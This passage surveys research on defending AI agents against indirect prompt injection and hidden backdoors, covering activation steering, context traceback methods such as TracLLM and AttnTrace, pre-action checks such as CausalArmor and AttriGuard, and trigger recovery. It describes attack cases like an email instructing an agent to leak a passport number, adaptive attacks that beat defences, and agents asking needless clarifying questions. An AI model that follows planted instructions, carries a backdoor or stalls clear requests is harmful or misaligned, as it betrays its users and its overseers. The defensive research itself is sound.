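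*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. An agent that summarises an email has to treat any command in it as data. The researchers wrote 1,440 prompts that presented the same command either as an instruction ("Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76") or as data ("Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76"), with and without quotation marks. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two roles.

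The strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of data, was 0.924 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation reached 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

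To edit the signal, they calculated a role direction $d$, the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1. They then took 100 pairs of requests that need different tools, such as "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" and "Could you compute 24 plus 76?". At the last token before the reply, they copied only the part of the activation that lies along $d$ from the weather run into the calculator run:

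$$h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h^{\text{weather}} - h)\big)$$

If the activation's coordinate along $d$ is 1 in the calculator run and 4 in the weather run, the patch adds $3d$ and leaves everything else unchanged. The table gives the average shift in logits towards the weather tool and, in brackets, how often the model's choice flipped:

| Layer (Qwen2.5 7B) | Whole activation | Only along $d$ | Everything except $d$ |
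|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 (0%) | 0.08 (0%) | 0.06 (0%) |
| 12 | 0.22 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) | 0.12 (0%) |
| 16 | 1.21 (0%) | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) |
| 18 | 34.42 (100%) | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) |
| 20 | 41.05 (100%) | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) |
| 22 | 47.11 (100%) | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) |

In an easier test, a probe decoded the role perfectly at layer 4, long before the layers where patching the role signal had any effect on the choice of tool.

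The column for the whole activation shows that, up to layer 16, even copying everything at this position never changed the choice. This is presumably because later attention heads could still read the request for a calculation from earlier tokens. The failures in these layers therefore don't show that the role signal in particular has no effect.

The late successes should also be interpreted carefully. Both prompts in a pair are genuine user requests, so they share a role but need different tools. If copying the coordinate along $d$ switches the tool, that coordinate must reflect the tool as well as the role by layer 18. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the patch shows what the model is sensitive to but doesn't establish how an unmodified run uses the direction.

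### From tool choices to attacks

They next tried to stop attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while an attacker plants instructions in what they read. They used a new direction, the difference between runs in which the attack succeeded and runs in which the agent resisted it. The edit measures how far the activation lies beyond the average for harmless prompts along this direction, then subtracts $\lambda$ times that excess. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation would return to the average. The larger tests used $\lambda = 32$, which pushes the activation far below the average, turning an excess of 1 into a shortfall of 31.

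On 240 attacks in the chat application Slack, it lowered the success rate from 34.6% to 21.2%. On 240 attacks in an office workspace, a direction learned from workspace runs lowered the rate from 31.2% to 18.8%. The agents' performance on their intended tasks changed by less than two percentage points. But the role direction, which had flipped almost every tool choice, left the success rate of the Slack attacks at 33.8%, about the same as a random direction did.

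The position of the edit mattered as well. On a separate set of 96 attack runs with Qwen, the success rates were:

| Position of the edit (layer 20) | Probe AUROC there | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84.4% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% |
| The injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% |
| A random token | 0.504 | 83.3% |

The probe worked best just before the action, but editing there worked slightly less well than editing the injected text. The difference was only three runs, and both edits clearly beat the edit at the random position. Llama showed the same pattern.

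Moving the single edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the attack success rate from 31.3% to 54.2%. Nearly all of the rise came from runs with three or more steps, where the rate went from 38.6% to 84.1%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the overall rate back down to 32.3%, and editing at both layers 20 and 22 gave 27.1%. A plausible reason is that the model uses the injected text again in later layers, but the researchers did not identify which components do this.

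Directions that reduced attack success transferred poorly between sources of text. One learned from simple tool outputs cut attack success on such outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% but had almost no effect on Slack or on instructions planted in an agent's memory. A direction learned from memory attacks lowered their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5%. The role signal itself was readable across sources and depended little on them. Removing the part of the activations that identified the source lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.958.

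The edits also failed against attackers who adapted to them. On Llama, such attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the fixed edit and 27.4% with it. Defences that remove text from the prompt, covered in the next section, don't depend on finding a direction like this.

### A correct belief that the decision ignores

In Qwen, the early edits failed wherever the researchers could read the role but the model had not yet selected a tool. Editing a signal can also have no effect at a layer where other edits work. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though the workspace contains only one such draft. Most of the models they studied asked unnecessary questions on more than 80% of clear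 requests.

One probe detected whether the request was ambiguous, and another detected whether the model was about to ask a question. In four of the five model families, the first probe indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked. In the two families where this signal was edited, making it more strongly "clear" removed at most 1 question in 74. Making it "ambiguous" when the model was about to act caused at most 1 extra question in 12. Teaching the model to recognise ambiguity better would therefore target something that already works.

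Editing along the decision direction instead turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. On Qwen, 95% of the edited responses acted on the right item. These rates come from a large edit that pushes the activation well past its typical value for acting. An edit that stopped at the typical value turned only 12% to 20% of the questions into actions in four families and 75% in the fifth. The researchers tested random directions only at this milder strength, where the random edits changed at most 1 case in 74, so the larger edit has no random-direction control.

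The edit was still useful in practice. In three tests of 200 requests each, the researchers applied it only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question. Total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions led a simulated supervisor to step in more often in all three tests. On Gemma, however, a direction for the general style of asking changed the model's choice more effectively than the decision direction, even though the decision direction explained that choice best.

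### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Changing a model permanently means editing its weights, and locating a behaviour seems like the natural way to choose which ones. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way in 2022. Their tracing procedure pointed to the middle MLP layers, and their editing method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing one such layer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a fact predicts where an edit to it will succeed. The test used 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects ($\rho = -0.13$), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

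ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor of success for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact. It did best on the artificial task of making the model give the right answer despite noise in the input, which closely resembles the tracing procedure, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

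Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing shows where a fact passes through the network during a run, which may not be where an edit works best. How closely tracing effects match editing success also depends on the model. Park and Jo compared the averages of both across layers in two diffusion language models. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

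A successful edit also doesn't reliably show where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. Simple edits worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edits, editing 16 random heads often worked just as well, and about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and editing five of them was equally effective. An optimised edit can apparently create a behaviour in heads that had no special role in it before.

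Localisation sometimes helps. Zavattari and colleagues trained small additions to the weights, either in all layers or only in those where their edits had worked. On Qwen, the restricted version met all their criteria, while training all layers made the model stop asking some questions it needed to ask. In three other model families, training all layers did better, and in the fifth the result varied between runs. They had written down two rules for predicting which approach would do better, and both failed.

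### Searching for what is sufficient

Instead of locating a cause and hoping that an edit there will work, a program can search directly for edits that do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for a small set of units in an attribution graph that keeps the output the same when the prompt changes. They call such a set of units and fixed values a rule $r$, and they define its precision as

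$$\text{Prec}(r, x) = P\big[f(x' \mid \text{do}(r)) = f(x)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's next token for prompt $x$, $x'$ is a randomly altered version of the prompt, and $\text{do}(r)$ means the program holds the units at their fixed values. If the next token stays the same for 9 of 10 altered prompts, the precision is 90%.

The program draws an attribution graph for each altered prompt and ranks the units by their average contribution. It goes down the list and keeps each unit that raises precision, until precision reaches 90%. Finally, it tries removing the units one at a time and drops any that aren't needed.

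On Gemma 2 2B, the search reached a precision of 91.9% for film reviews by holding an average of 1.5 units, and 92.6% for factual sentences by holding an average of 2.8. These figures are just above 90% partly because the search stops at that level. Holding the three, five or ten units with the highest attribution scores gave a precision of only 31% to 50%, so a high attribution score is a poor guide to which units can keep an output from changing.

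The program also holds each unit at 6.5 times its highest observed activation. The researchers tuned a multiplier for the comparison method too, so the strength of the intervention alone doesn't explain the difference in results. But a unit that determines the answer at 6.5 times its normal maximum may contribute little at normal levels. A rule also gives only a sufficient condition for the output, so switching off its units may not stop that output.

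In a second test, the researchers used a few Chinese prompts to find units that kept the output in Chinese, then held those units fixed while the model completed English sentences. The model wrote Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% when they asked for Chinese in the prompt and 14.8% when they used the top five units from an attribution graph. With every method, the Chinese continuations had low similarity in meaning to the English text (0.22 to 0.29), so the test is clearer evidence of control over language than over content.

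### What makes a structure usable

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why some edits work and others don't. Let $v$ be a small edit to an activation, $J$ the slopes that turn it into changes in the logits, and $p$ the current token probabilities. Let $r$ be 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

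$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. Capacity is how much the edit affects the output at all. Responsiveness is low when the concept is almost impossible in this context or already almost certain. Alignment is whether the edit favours the right tokens.

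Suppose "green" has a probability of 0.2 and an edit raises its logit by 0.5, leaving the other tokens' logits unchanged. The capacity is 0.2, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment 1, so the formula predicts that the probability will rise by 0.08, while the exact rise is 0.092. If "green" started at 0.01, the same increase in its logit would raise its probability by less than 0.01.

In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that an edit along a concept's direction suppressed the concept. Alignment also varied within a prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the final word. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final word, although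 the final word had more capacity.

The best direction for a concept also changed from one context to another. When a direction from one context was used in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the best local direction. This could explain why the edits against Slack attacks had so little effect elsewhere, though nobody has measured the three factors on those attacks.

Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. Compared with ordinary probes, these improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on signals that the rest of the network hardly uses. But the simple difference between average activations often steered about as well as the new probes.

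### When reading a signal is enough

In some cases, editing the part of a model that carries information does control the related behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that distinguishes two languages reliably changed the output language across several model families. The best layer varied with the model and the pair of languages. Removing the direction didn't erase the model's information about language, so the model also represented language elsewhere.

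A model's output language is easy to steer because it affects nearly every token. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a harder case, where a model receives conflicting instructions about the format of its answer. The direction that best separated the conflicts steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition, but an average of four separate probes gave real control. Another setting had some success on an automatic check, but 98.3% of its responses were loops of repeated text.

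The inference from explanation to control is safest when the edit comes too late for the model to recover the original information from other positions, the direction comes from the behaviour itself in the same kind of context, and the desired output is already reasonably likely. Even then, the edit still needs to be tested on new prompts against random edits of equal strength. If it succeeds, it is a usable control for those prompts, even if the model normally reaches its answer in another way.

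### Changing only the explanation

A model's explanation can sometimes be changed substantially while its behaviour stays the same. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence of safety when whoever supplied the model or the text had a reason to influence the explanation. An auditor should then trust it only as far as its predictions hold up in experiments the supplier did not choose.

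## Finding the text that hijacked a model

An AI agent that reads email, web pages and tool outputs takes in text from people who have no authority to direct it. In an indirect prompt injection, one of them hides instructions in the text and the agent follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack by this lack of authority. The attacker doesn't have to contact the agent, because the agent finds the text while doing a legitimate task. For example, a user asks the agent to summarize the day's unread messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger.

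An attacker can also plant false statements instead of instructions in a knowledge source. If a search step retrieves five documents that name the wrong chief executive, the model will probably repeat the mistake. Text written without malice can mislead a model too. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit.

Tracing can help after an incident, when an investigator has a bad output and can wait minutes to learn which passage produced it. It can also help before an agent acts, when a program has seconds to decide whether the agent should go ahead. The second job is harder because the program must also decide whether there is an attack at all. The methods below all work on the text in the prompt, whereas Yu, Xing and colleagues tested edits to activations against injections.

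### Searching a long context in groups

Context traceback means finding the passages in a long input that led to an output. Estimating a Shapley value for each of several hundred passages takes too many runs, so Wang, Zou and colleagues designed TracLLM to search in groups. The user chooses the number of passages to find, $K$. The program repeatedly halves the context until there are more than $K$ groups. It scores each group by its contribution to the probability of the output, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in two. It repeats the scoring and splitting until every remaining group is a single passage.

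Suppose there are 200 passages, $K$ is 2, and the attacker's texts are passages 37 and 161. The search starts with four groups of 50. If the scores are accurate, it keeps passages 1–50 and 151–200. It then scores four groups of 25 and keeps 26–50 and 151–175. In later rounds the largest groups have 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1 passage. The search takes seven rounds and computes at most 28 group scores, while scoring each passage separately would take 200.

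The saving in the amount of text processed is larger. A sampled Shapley estimate adds passages one at a time. With 200 passages, each random order requires runs on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 200 passages, for a total of 20,100. The seven rounds of the group search process about 1,000 passages per order.

TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the changes in probability, whereas a Shapley value averages the changes over all the sampled orders. Suppose the context contains five copies of an instruction, and any one of them raises the probability of the output from 0 to 0.8. A copy changes the probability only if it comes before the other four, which happens in one order out of five. Its Shapley value is 0.16, but the average of its largest 20% of changes is 0.8. If two passages raise the probability to 0.8 only when both are present, each one's score goes from 0.4 to 0.8. The scores no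 longer add up to the total effect, but this matters little if the aim is to find the passages that caused the output.

Finally, TracLLM runs the search with three scoring methods: single-part scores, leave-one-out and Shapley values. It doubles the leave-one-out scores to make them comparable with the others, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores, so a passage that one method misses can still rank high.

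Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if $K$ is large enough and the passages either produce the output only when all are present or can each produce it alone. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and doesn't cover mixtures of the two cases. Suppose passages A and B produce the output only together, and passage C produces it alone. If A and C are in the same group, adding B's group never changes the output, so B's group scores 0 and the search may drop it. The search would then report C, but A and B would still produce the output after someone removed C.

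Running the search again after each removal would catch this. Wang, Zou and colleagues do this when there may be more than $K$ malicious passages, and stop when the output changes. With ten planted instructions and $K = 5$, they needed an average of 2.11 searches.

### How much TracLLM finds

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and six datasets. Three contain long documents: stories (NarrativeQA), meeting transcripts (QMSum) and collections of Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue). The researchers took 100 documents from each dataset and, at five random places in each document, inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They then divided the text into 100-word passages. The other three datasets (NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) are sets of questions, each with a database of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, the researchers planted five malicious texts in the database, and the system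 retrieved 50 texts for the model to read. Every tracing method had to select five passages.

TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts on NQ, 80% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. On the long documents, 94% to 98% of the passages it flagged were malicious, but it found only 77% to 84% of all the malicious passages. Much of that gap comes from the test, where an inserted instruction can run across two passages, so there are often more than five malicious passages to find.

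Removing the identified passages and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence that they caused the output. In a version of the test with three malicious texts per question, removing them lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 7% on NQ and from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue. On NQ, the model gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time even without an attack.

### Faster tracing with attention

Attention weights can work well for locating a planted passage, even though they are a poor measure of influence. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) starts with the attention from the response to each passage, averaged over all heads and layers, and corrects two problems with this average.

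The first problem is that attention within a passage gathers on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest token weights in each passage. The second is that attention weights sum to one, so several passages that push towards the same answer have to share them. AttnTrace draws $B = 30$ random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and scores passage $t$ by

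$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,t \in C_b} e_b(t)$$

where $e_b(t)$ is the average of the five highest weights in passage $t$ when the prompt contains only subset $C_b$. If there are five malicious passages, a subset contains two of them on average, so each competes with fewer others for attention.

The table shows the share of named passages that were malicious and the time per output. On NQ and HotpotQA, that share also equals the share of malicious texts that each method found.

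| Method | MuSiQue | Seconds | NQ | Seconds | HotpotQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 | 24% | 32.5 | 27% | 27.1 |
| Single-part scores | 94% | 4.2 | 87% | 1.8 | 77% | 2.1 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 68% | 455.9 | 82% | 152.2 | 75% | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 410.7 | 83% | 179.5 | 74% | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 | 89% | 144.2 | 80% | 135.3 |
| Plain average attention | 77% | 2.1 | 87% | 0.8 | 75% | 0.8 |
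| AttnTrace | 99% | 21.7 | 96% | 8.5 | 95% | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate and ran 17 to 19 times faster than TracLLM. Single-part scoring took about 1% as long as TracLLM and was nearly as accurate, because each planted text could produce the wrong answer by itself. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted text left others that could still produce the wrong answer.

In a harder test, where two planted texts must work together, single-part scoring found only 14% of the malicious passages when the attack used instructions and 36% when it used false documents. TracLLM and AttnTrace both found more than 90%. When the database contained just one malicious text, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, compared with 78% for single-part scoring. An attacker may well plant only one or two texts, so these results matter more in practice than the near tie in the table.

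AttnTrace needs access to attention weights, which companies don't provide for closed models. Wang, Geng and colleagues therefore ran Llama 3.1 8B on the context and the closed model's response, and used Llama's attention weights instead. The five passages AttnTrace ranked highest this way also mattered to GPT-5. Removing them from GPT-5's context lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 0% for planted instructions and from 42% to 4% for false documents.

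The AttnTrace paper also tests the method on a research paper with a hidden instruction to write a favourable review. GPT-4o mini recommended accepting the paper. Using Llama, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the 18,350 words and ranked the segment with the hidden instruction first. This test covered only one paper. The newspaper Nikkei found such hidden instructions in papers by researchers from 14 universities.

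Against attackers who adapted to AttnTrace, it found 77% to 100% of the malicious passages, depending on the attack.

Both methods always name the requested number of passages, even if the context is harmless, so they need a separate way to decide whether there was an attack. When Wang, Geng and colleagues gave long contexts to an existing injection detector, DataSentinel, it classified every harmless one as malicious. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the false alarm rate fell to 6%, but the detector missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

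### Why not ask the model for its sources?

Asking the model to cite the passages behind its answer takes one or two seconds. On MuSiQue, only 22% of the passages that Llama 3.1 8B cited were malicious. GPT-4o did much better, finding 88% of the planted texts on NQ and HotpotQA, which was more than TracLLM found on HotpotQA.

The model has to read the attacker's text to produce the citations, so an attack may also affect the citations an investigator gets. When Wang, Zou and colleagues added wording to the malicious texts to influence the citation step, GPT-4o's results fell to 50% on NQ, 55% on HotpotQA and 37% on MS MARCO. Removing passages avoids this problem because the investigator measures how the model's output changes instead of relying on its citations. The investigator can still use the citations to choose which passages to remove first.

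### Checking influence before an action

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use tracing to stop an attack before it does damage. Their system checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file, and lets the agent search and read freely. When the agent proposes a privileged action $Y$, the system measures the leave-one-out influence of the user's request and of each untrusted passage, which is usually the output of one tool call. For a piece of context $X$, the score is

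$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

where $C$ is the whole context and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the action, including any reasoning that goes with it. The system flags a passage $S$ if it outweighs the user's request $U$:

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

The default margin $\tau$ is 0, and a higher margin flags more passages. Suppose an action has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −4, which falls to −6 without the user's request and to −44 without a particular email. Dividing each drop by 20 gives the request a score of 0.1 and the email a score of 2, so the system flags the email. Dividing by length doesn't affect the default rule, because it divides both scores by the same number, but it keeps other margins comparable between short and long actions.

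If the system flags a passage, a language model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the relevant facts. The system also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after that passage, then has the agent choose again. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, because the agent had sometimes already accepted the attacker's instruction in its reasoning.

Calculating the influence scores requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the scores with a smaller proxy model, Gemma 3 12B, and process all the altered contexts in one batch. The method works even if the attack wouldn't hijack the proxy, as long as the proxy assigns the proposed action a much lower probability when the malicious text is removed. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks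 and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. An attacker who knows which proxy is used could tailor an attack to it, so Kim and colleagues advise keeping the proxy secret or changing it regularly.

They tested the system on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 attack tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office settings. DoomArena has 115 retail tasks in which the attacker adapts to the conversation. The attack columns for AgentDojo give the range over three kinds of attack.

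| Agent and test | Normal tasks completed, no defence | Normal tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time on normal tasks (no defence = 1) | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AgentDojo | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% |
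| Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 73.6% | 71.0% | 1.38 | 88.9% | 3.7% |

Attack success fell sharply, but the share of normal AgentDojo tasks that the two stronger agents completed also fell, by six or seven percentage points. PromptArmor, which cleans every tool output, was about as secure but had larger drawbacks. With the same three agents, it completed 41%, 74% and 77% of normal tasks and took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as running without a defence.

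Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

$$P(\text{success}) \le T\,M\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ the number of possible malicious actions. The margin $\beta$ is the agent's preference for the right action without the cleaned passages, and the margin $\gamma$ is how much more those passages support the right action than a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and a combined margin of 10, the limit is 0.2%. With a combined margin of 3, it exceeds 100% and is useless. The derivation also assumes that both margins are positive at every step, and therefore that the system flagged the right passages and cleaned them well.

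Using leave-one-out is a weakness. It found only 13% to 34% of the malicious passages in the traceback tests, because the attacker had planted several that were each enough for the attack to succeed. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack usually depends on one decisive passage, and their system did stop multi-step attacks in AgentDojo. Scoring passages in groups could handle redundant ones, but they leave that to future work.

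### Replaying a step with weaker text

Deleting a passage removes its facts along with its instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice with a 20-digit account number. Without the invoice, the model would have to guess the digits, which alone lowers the log-probability of the payment by about 20 × ln 10 ≈ 46. Removing the user's request may well lower it less, in which case the invoice would dominate the request even if the invoice is genuine. The cleaning step will probably leave the account number unchanged, so the payment could still go through, but with a delay and some risk of a mistake.

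*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewriting outside text instead of deleting it. A language model turns commands into statements about the text and code-like structures into ordinary prose, while keeping the facts. For example, a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's current step with the rewritten text and the same earlier actions, so a difference in the next action should come from the rewriting.

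AttriGuard allows a proposed tool call if the replay produces the same call. If only the details differ, a second language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the replay doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent. The agent keeps working from the original text because it completed fewer normal tasks when it acted on the weakened version (62% compared with 71% in one test).

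On AgentDojo, AttriGuard lowered the attack success rate to zero for four kinds of attack and four agents. The table gives the average attack success for the two agents that He and colleagues studied most closely:

| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AttriGuard | Normal tasks, no defence | Normal tasks, AttriGuard | Seconds per task, no defence | Seconds per task, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
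| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% | 11.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 54.4% | 14.2 | 41.2 |

There were only 92 normal tasks, so each completion rate has a standard error of about five points and the changes may be due to chance. The delay is clear, however. In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard nearly tripled the time per task during attacks. With the same Gemini model, CausalArmor took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long under attack as no defence. AttriGuard checks every tool call, not just the privileged ones, but it doesn't need token probabilities or a proxy. It does worse on long tasks because each legitimate call is another chance for the replay to differ by accident. With AttriGuard, Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 calls.

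He et al. also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and could try 200 times per case. These attackers succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences. Allowing 500 attempts didn't raise the figure for Gemini. The sample had only 61 cases, so 6.6% means four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. The adaptive attacks in DoomArena aren't directly comparable, because there the attacker responded to the conversation rather than to CausalArmor's design.

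Every successful attack on AttriGuard had a goal that could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task. In those cases, the user's request supports the attacker's action, so comparing influence reveals little.

### When the user asks for outside instructions

Both defences treat an action as suspicious if outside text mainly drove it. This fails when a user tells an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email, because the email should then determine what the assistant does. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about this kind of false alarm, in which causal signals make legitimate tool use look like an attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that influence alone can't identify hostile text, because legitimate evidence also affects a model's behaviour.

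Suppose one step in the email is to send the agenda to the team, and an attacker has added another, to send the customer list to an outside address. Each action has 20 tokens. With invented log-probabilities, CausalArmor's scores might be:

| Proposed action | Full context | Without the request | Without the email | Score of request | Score of email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agenda to the team | −3 | −13 | −53 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
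| Send the customer list outside | −4 | −10 | −54 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The default rule flags the email in both cases. To allow the first action and still flag the second, the lowered margin would have to fall within a very narrow range, which would differ from one email to the next.

The outcome then depends on the cleaning step. Kim and colleagues give a similar example in which a user asks a banking agent to follow the instructions in a file from the landlord. The file contains a notice that the rent will rise by 100, along with an attacker's request for a transfer. After cleaning, the agent ignored the transfer request and began updating the rent payment, as it should. But the rent increase was written as a fact. If the landlord had written "please change your standing order", a cleaning model told to remove instructions might have deleted the step the user wanted.

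AttriGuard would probably make the opposite mistake. The weakened email still contains both steps, and the user has asked the agent to follow them, so the agent could still take both actions in the replay. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their defence's scope, and they removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from AgentDojo because they involved either this kind of delegation or attacks that needed no tool. The rate of zero therefore doesn't cover cases where the user asks the agent to follow text that an attacker wrote.

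Partial delegation is easier to handle. If a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page may determine which of them gets the email, but the request doesn't allow a message to Carol. AttriGuard should catch an attempt to add one, because the page would be influencing more than the user allowed.

False facts remain a problem even without delegation. Suppose an attacker sends a fake invoice and the user asks the agent to pay it. AttriGuard's rewriting is supposed to preserve facts such as the account number, so the payment would appear in both runs. With CausalArmor, a fake invoice could have the same influence as a real one. Detecting the fraud requires checking the invoice against a trusted record.

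A defence needs to know what the user has authorised in order to separate the legitimate step from the attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) treats the same kind of source, such as an email, as trusted or untrusted depending on the policy, and limits delegated authority to the user's task and that policy. If the user asks the model to follow a colleague's steps for a meeting, sending an agenda to the team fits the request, but sending customer data to a stranger doesn't, however strongly the email supports it.

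When the policy doesn't settle whether to allow a flagged call, the system can leave the decision to the user. He et al. suggest having the user confirm such calls instead of blocking them. A trace would make that decision much easier, because the system could show the proposed message, its recipient and the line in the email that led to it.

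## Auditing models for hidden behaviours

Unlike an investigator tracing an injected instruction, an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may have neither a bad output nor a prompt that produces one, because the model may misbehave only with certain users or on certain topics. The tracing methods in earlier sections all need an output to explain, so the auditor first has to get the model to misbehave.

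Suppose an attacker trains a coding assistant to insert a security flaw whenever the prompt contains a particular three-token phrase, and to write sound code otherwise. Researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. On a prompt without the phrase, an attribution graph could explain the sound code correctly without revealing the backdoor. Finding the trigger is much easier once the auditor has a flawed response, because removing the phrase makes the flaw disappear. Even leave-one-out would find the trigger in that case.

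Getting that response is the hard part. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, a test on 100,000 typical prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b allows about $8 \times 10^{15}$ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 250,000 years. An auditor who suspects a specific flaw can set the flawed code as the response and score the prompt against it, but the scores only divide credit among words already in the prompt.

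### Recovering a trigger

One way around the search is to look for the trigger in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. The top-ranked token is part of the trigger. The method needs no data and no prior suspicion of a backdoor. Although it isn't a form of tracing, an auditor could put its top candidates in test prompts and start tracing from any odd response.

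When attackers adapted their training to defeat the method, recovery fell to zero while the backdoors kept working, so a clean scan doesn't show that a model has no backdoor.

Research that does use tracing mostly starts from a known trigger. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language. They used activation patching to find the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the language. The two lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all distinct heads.

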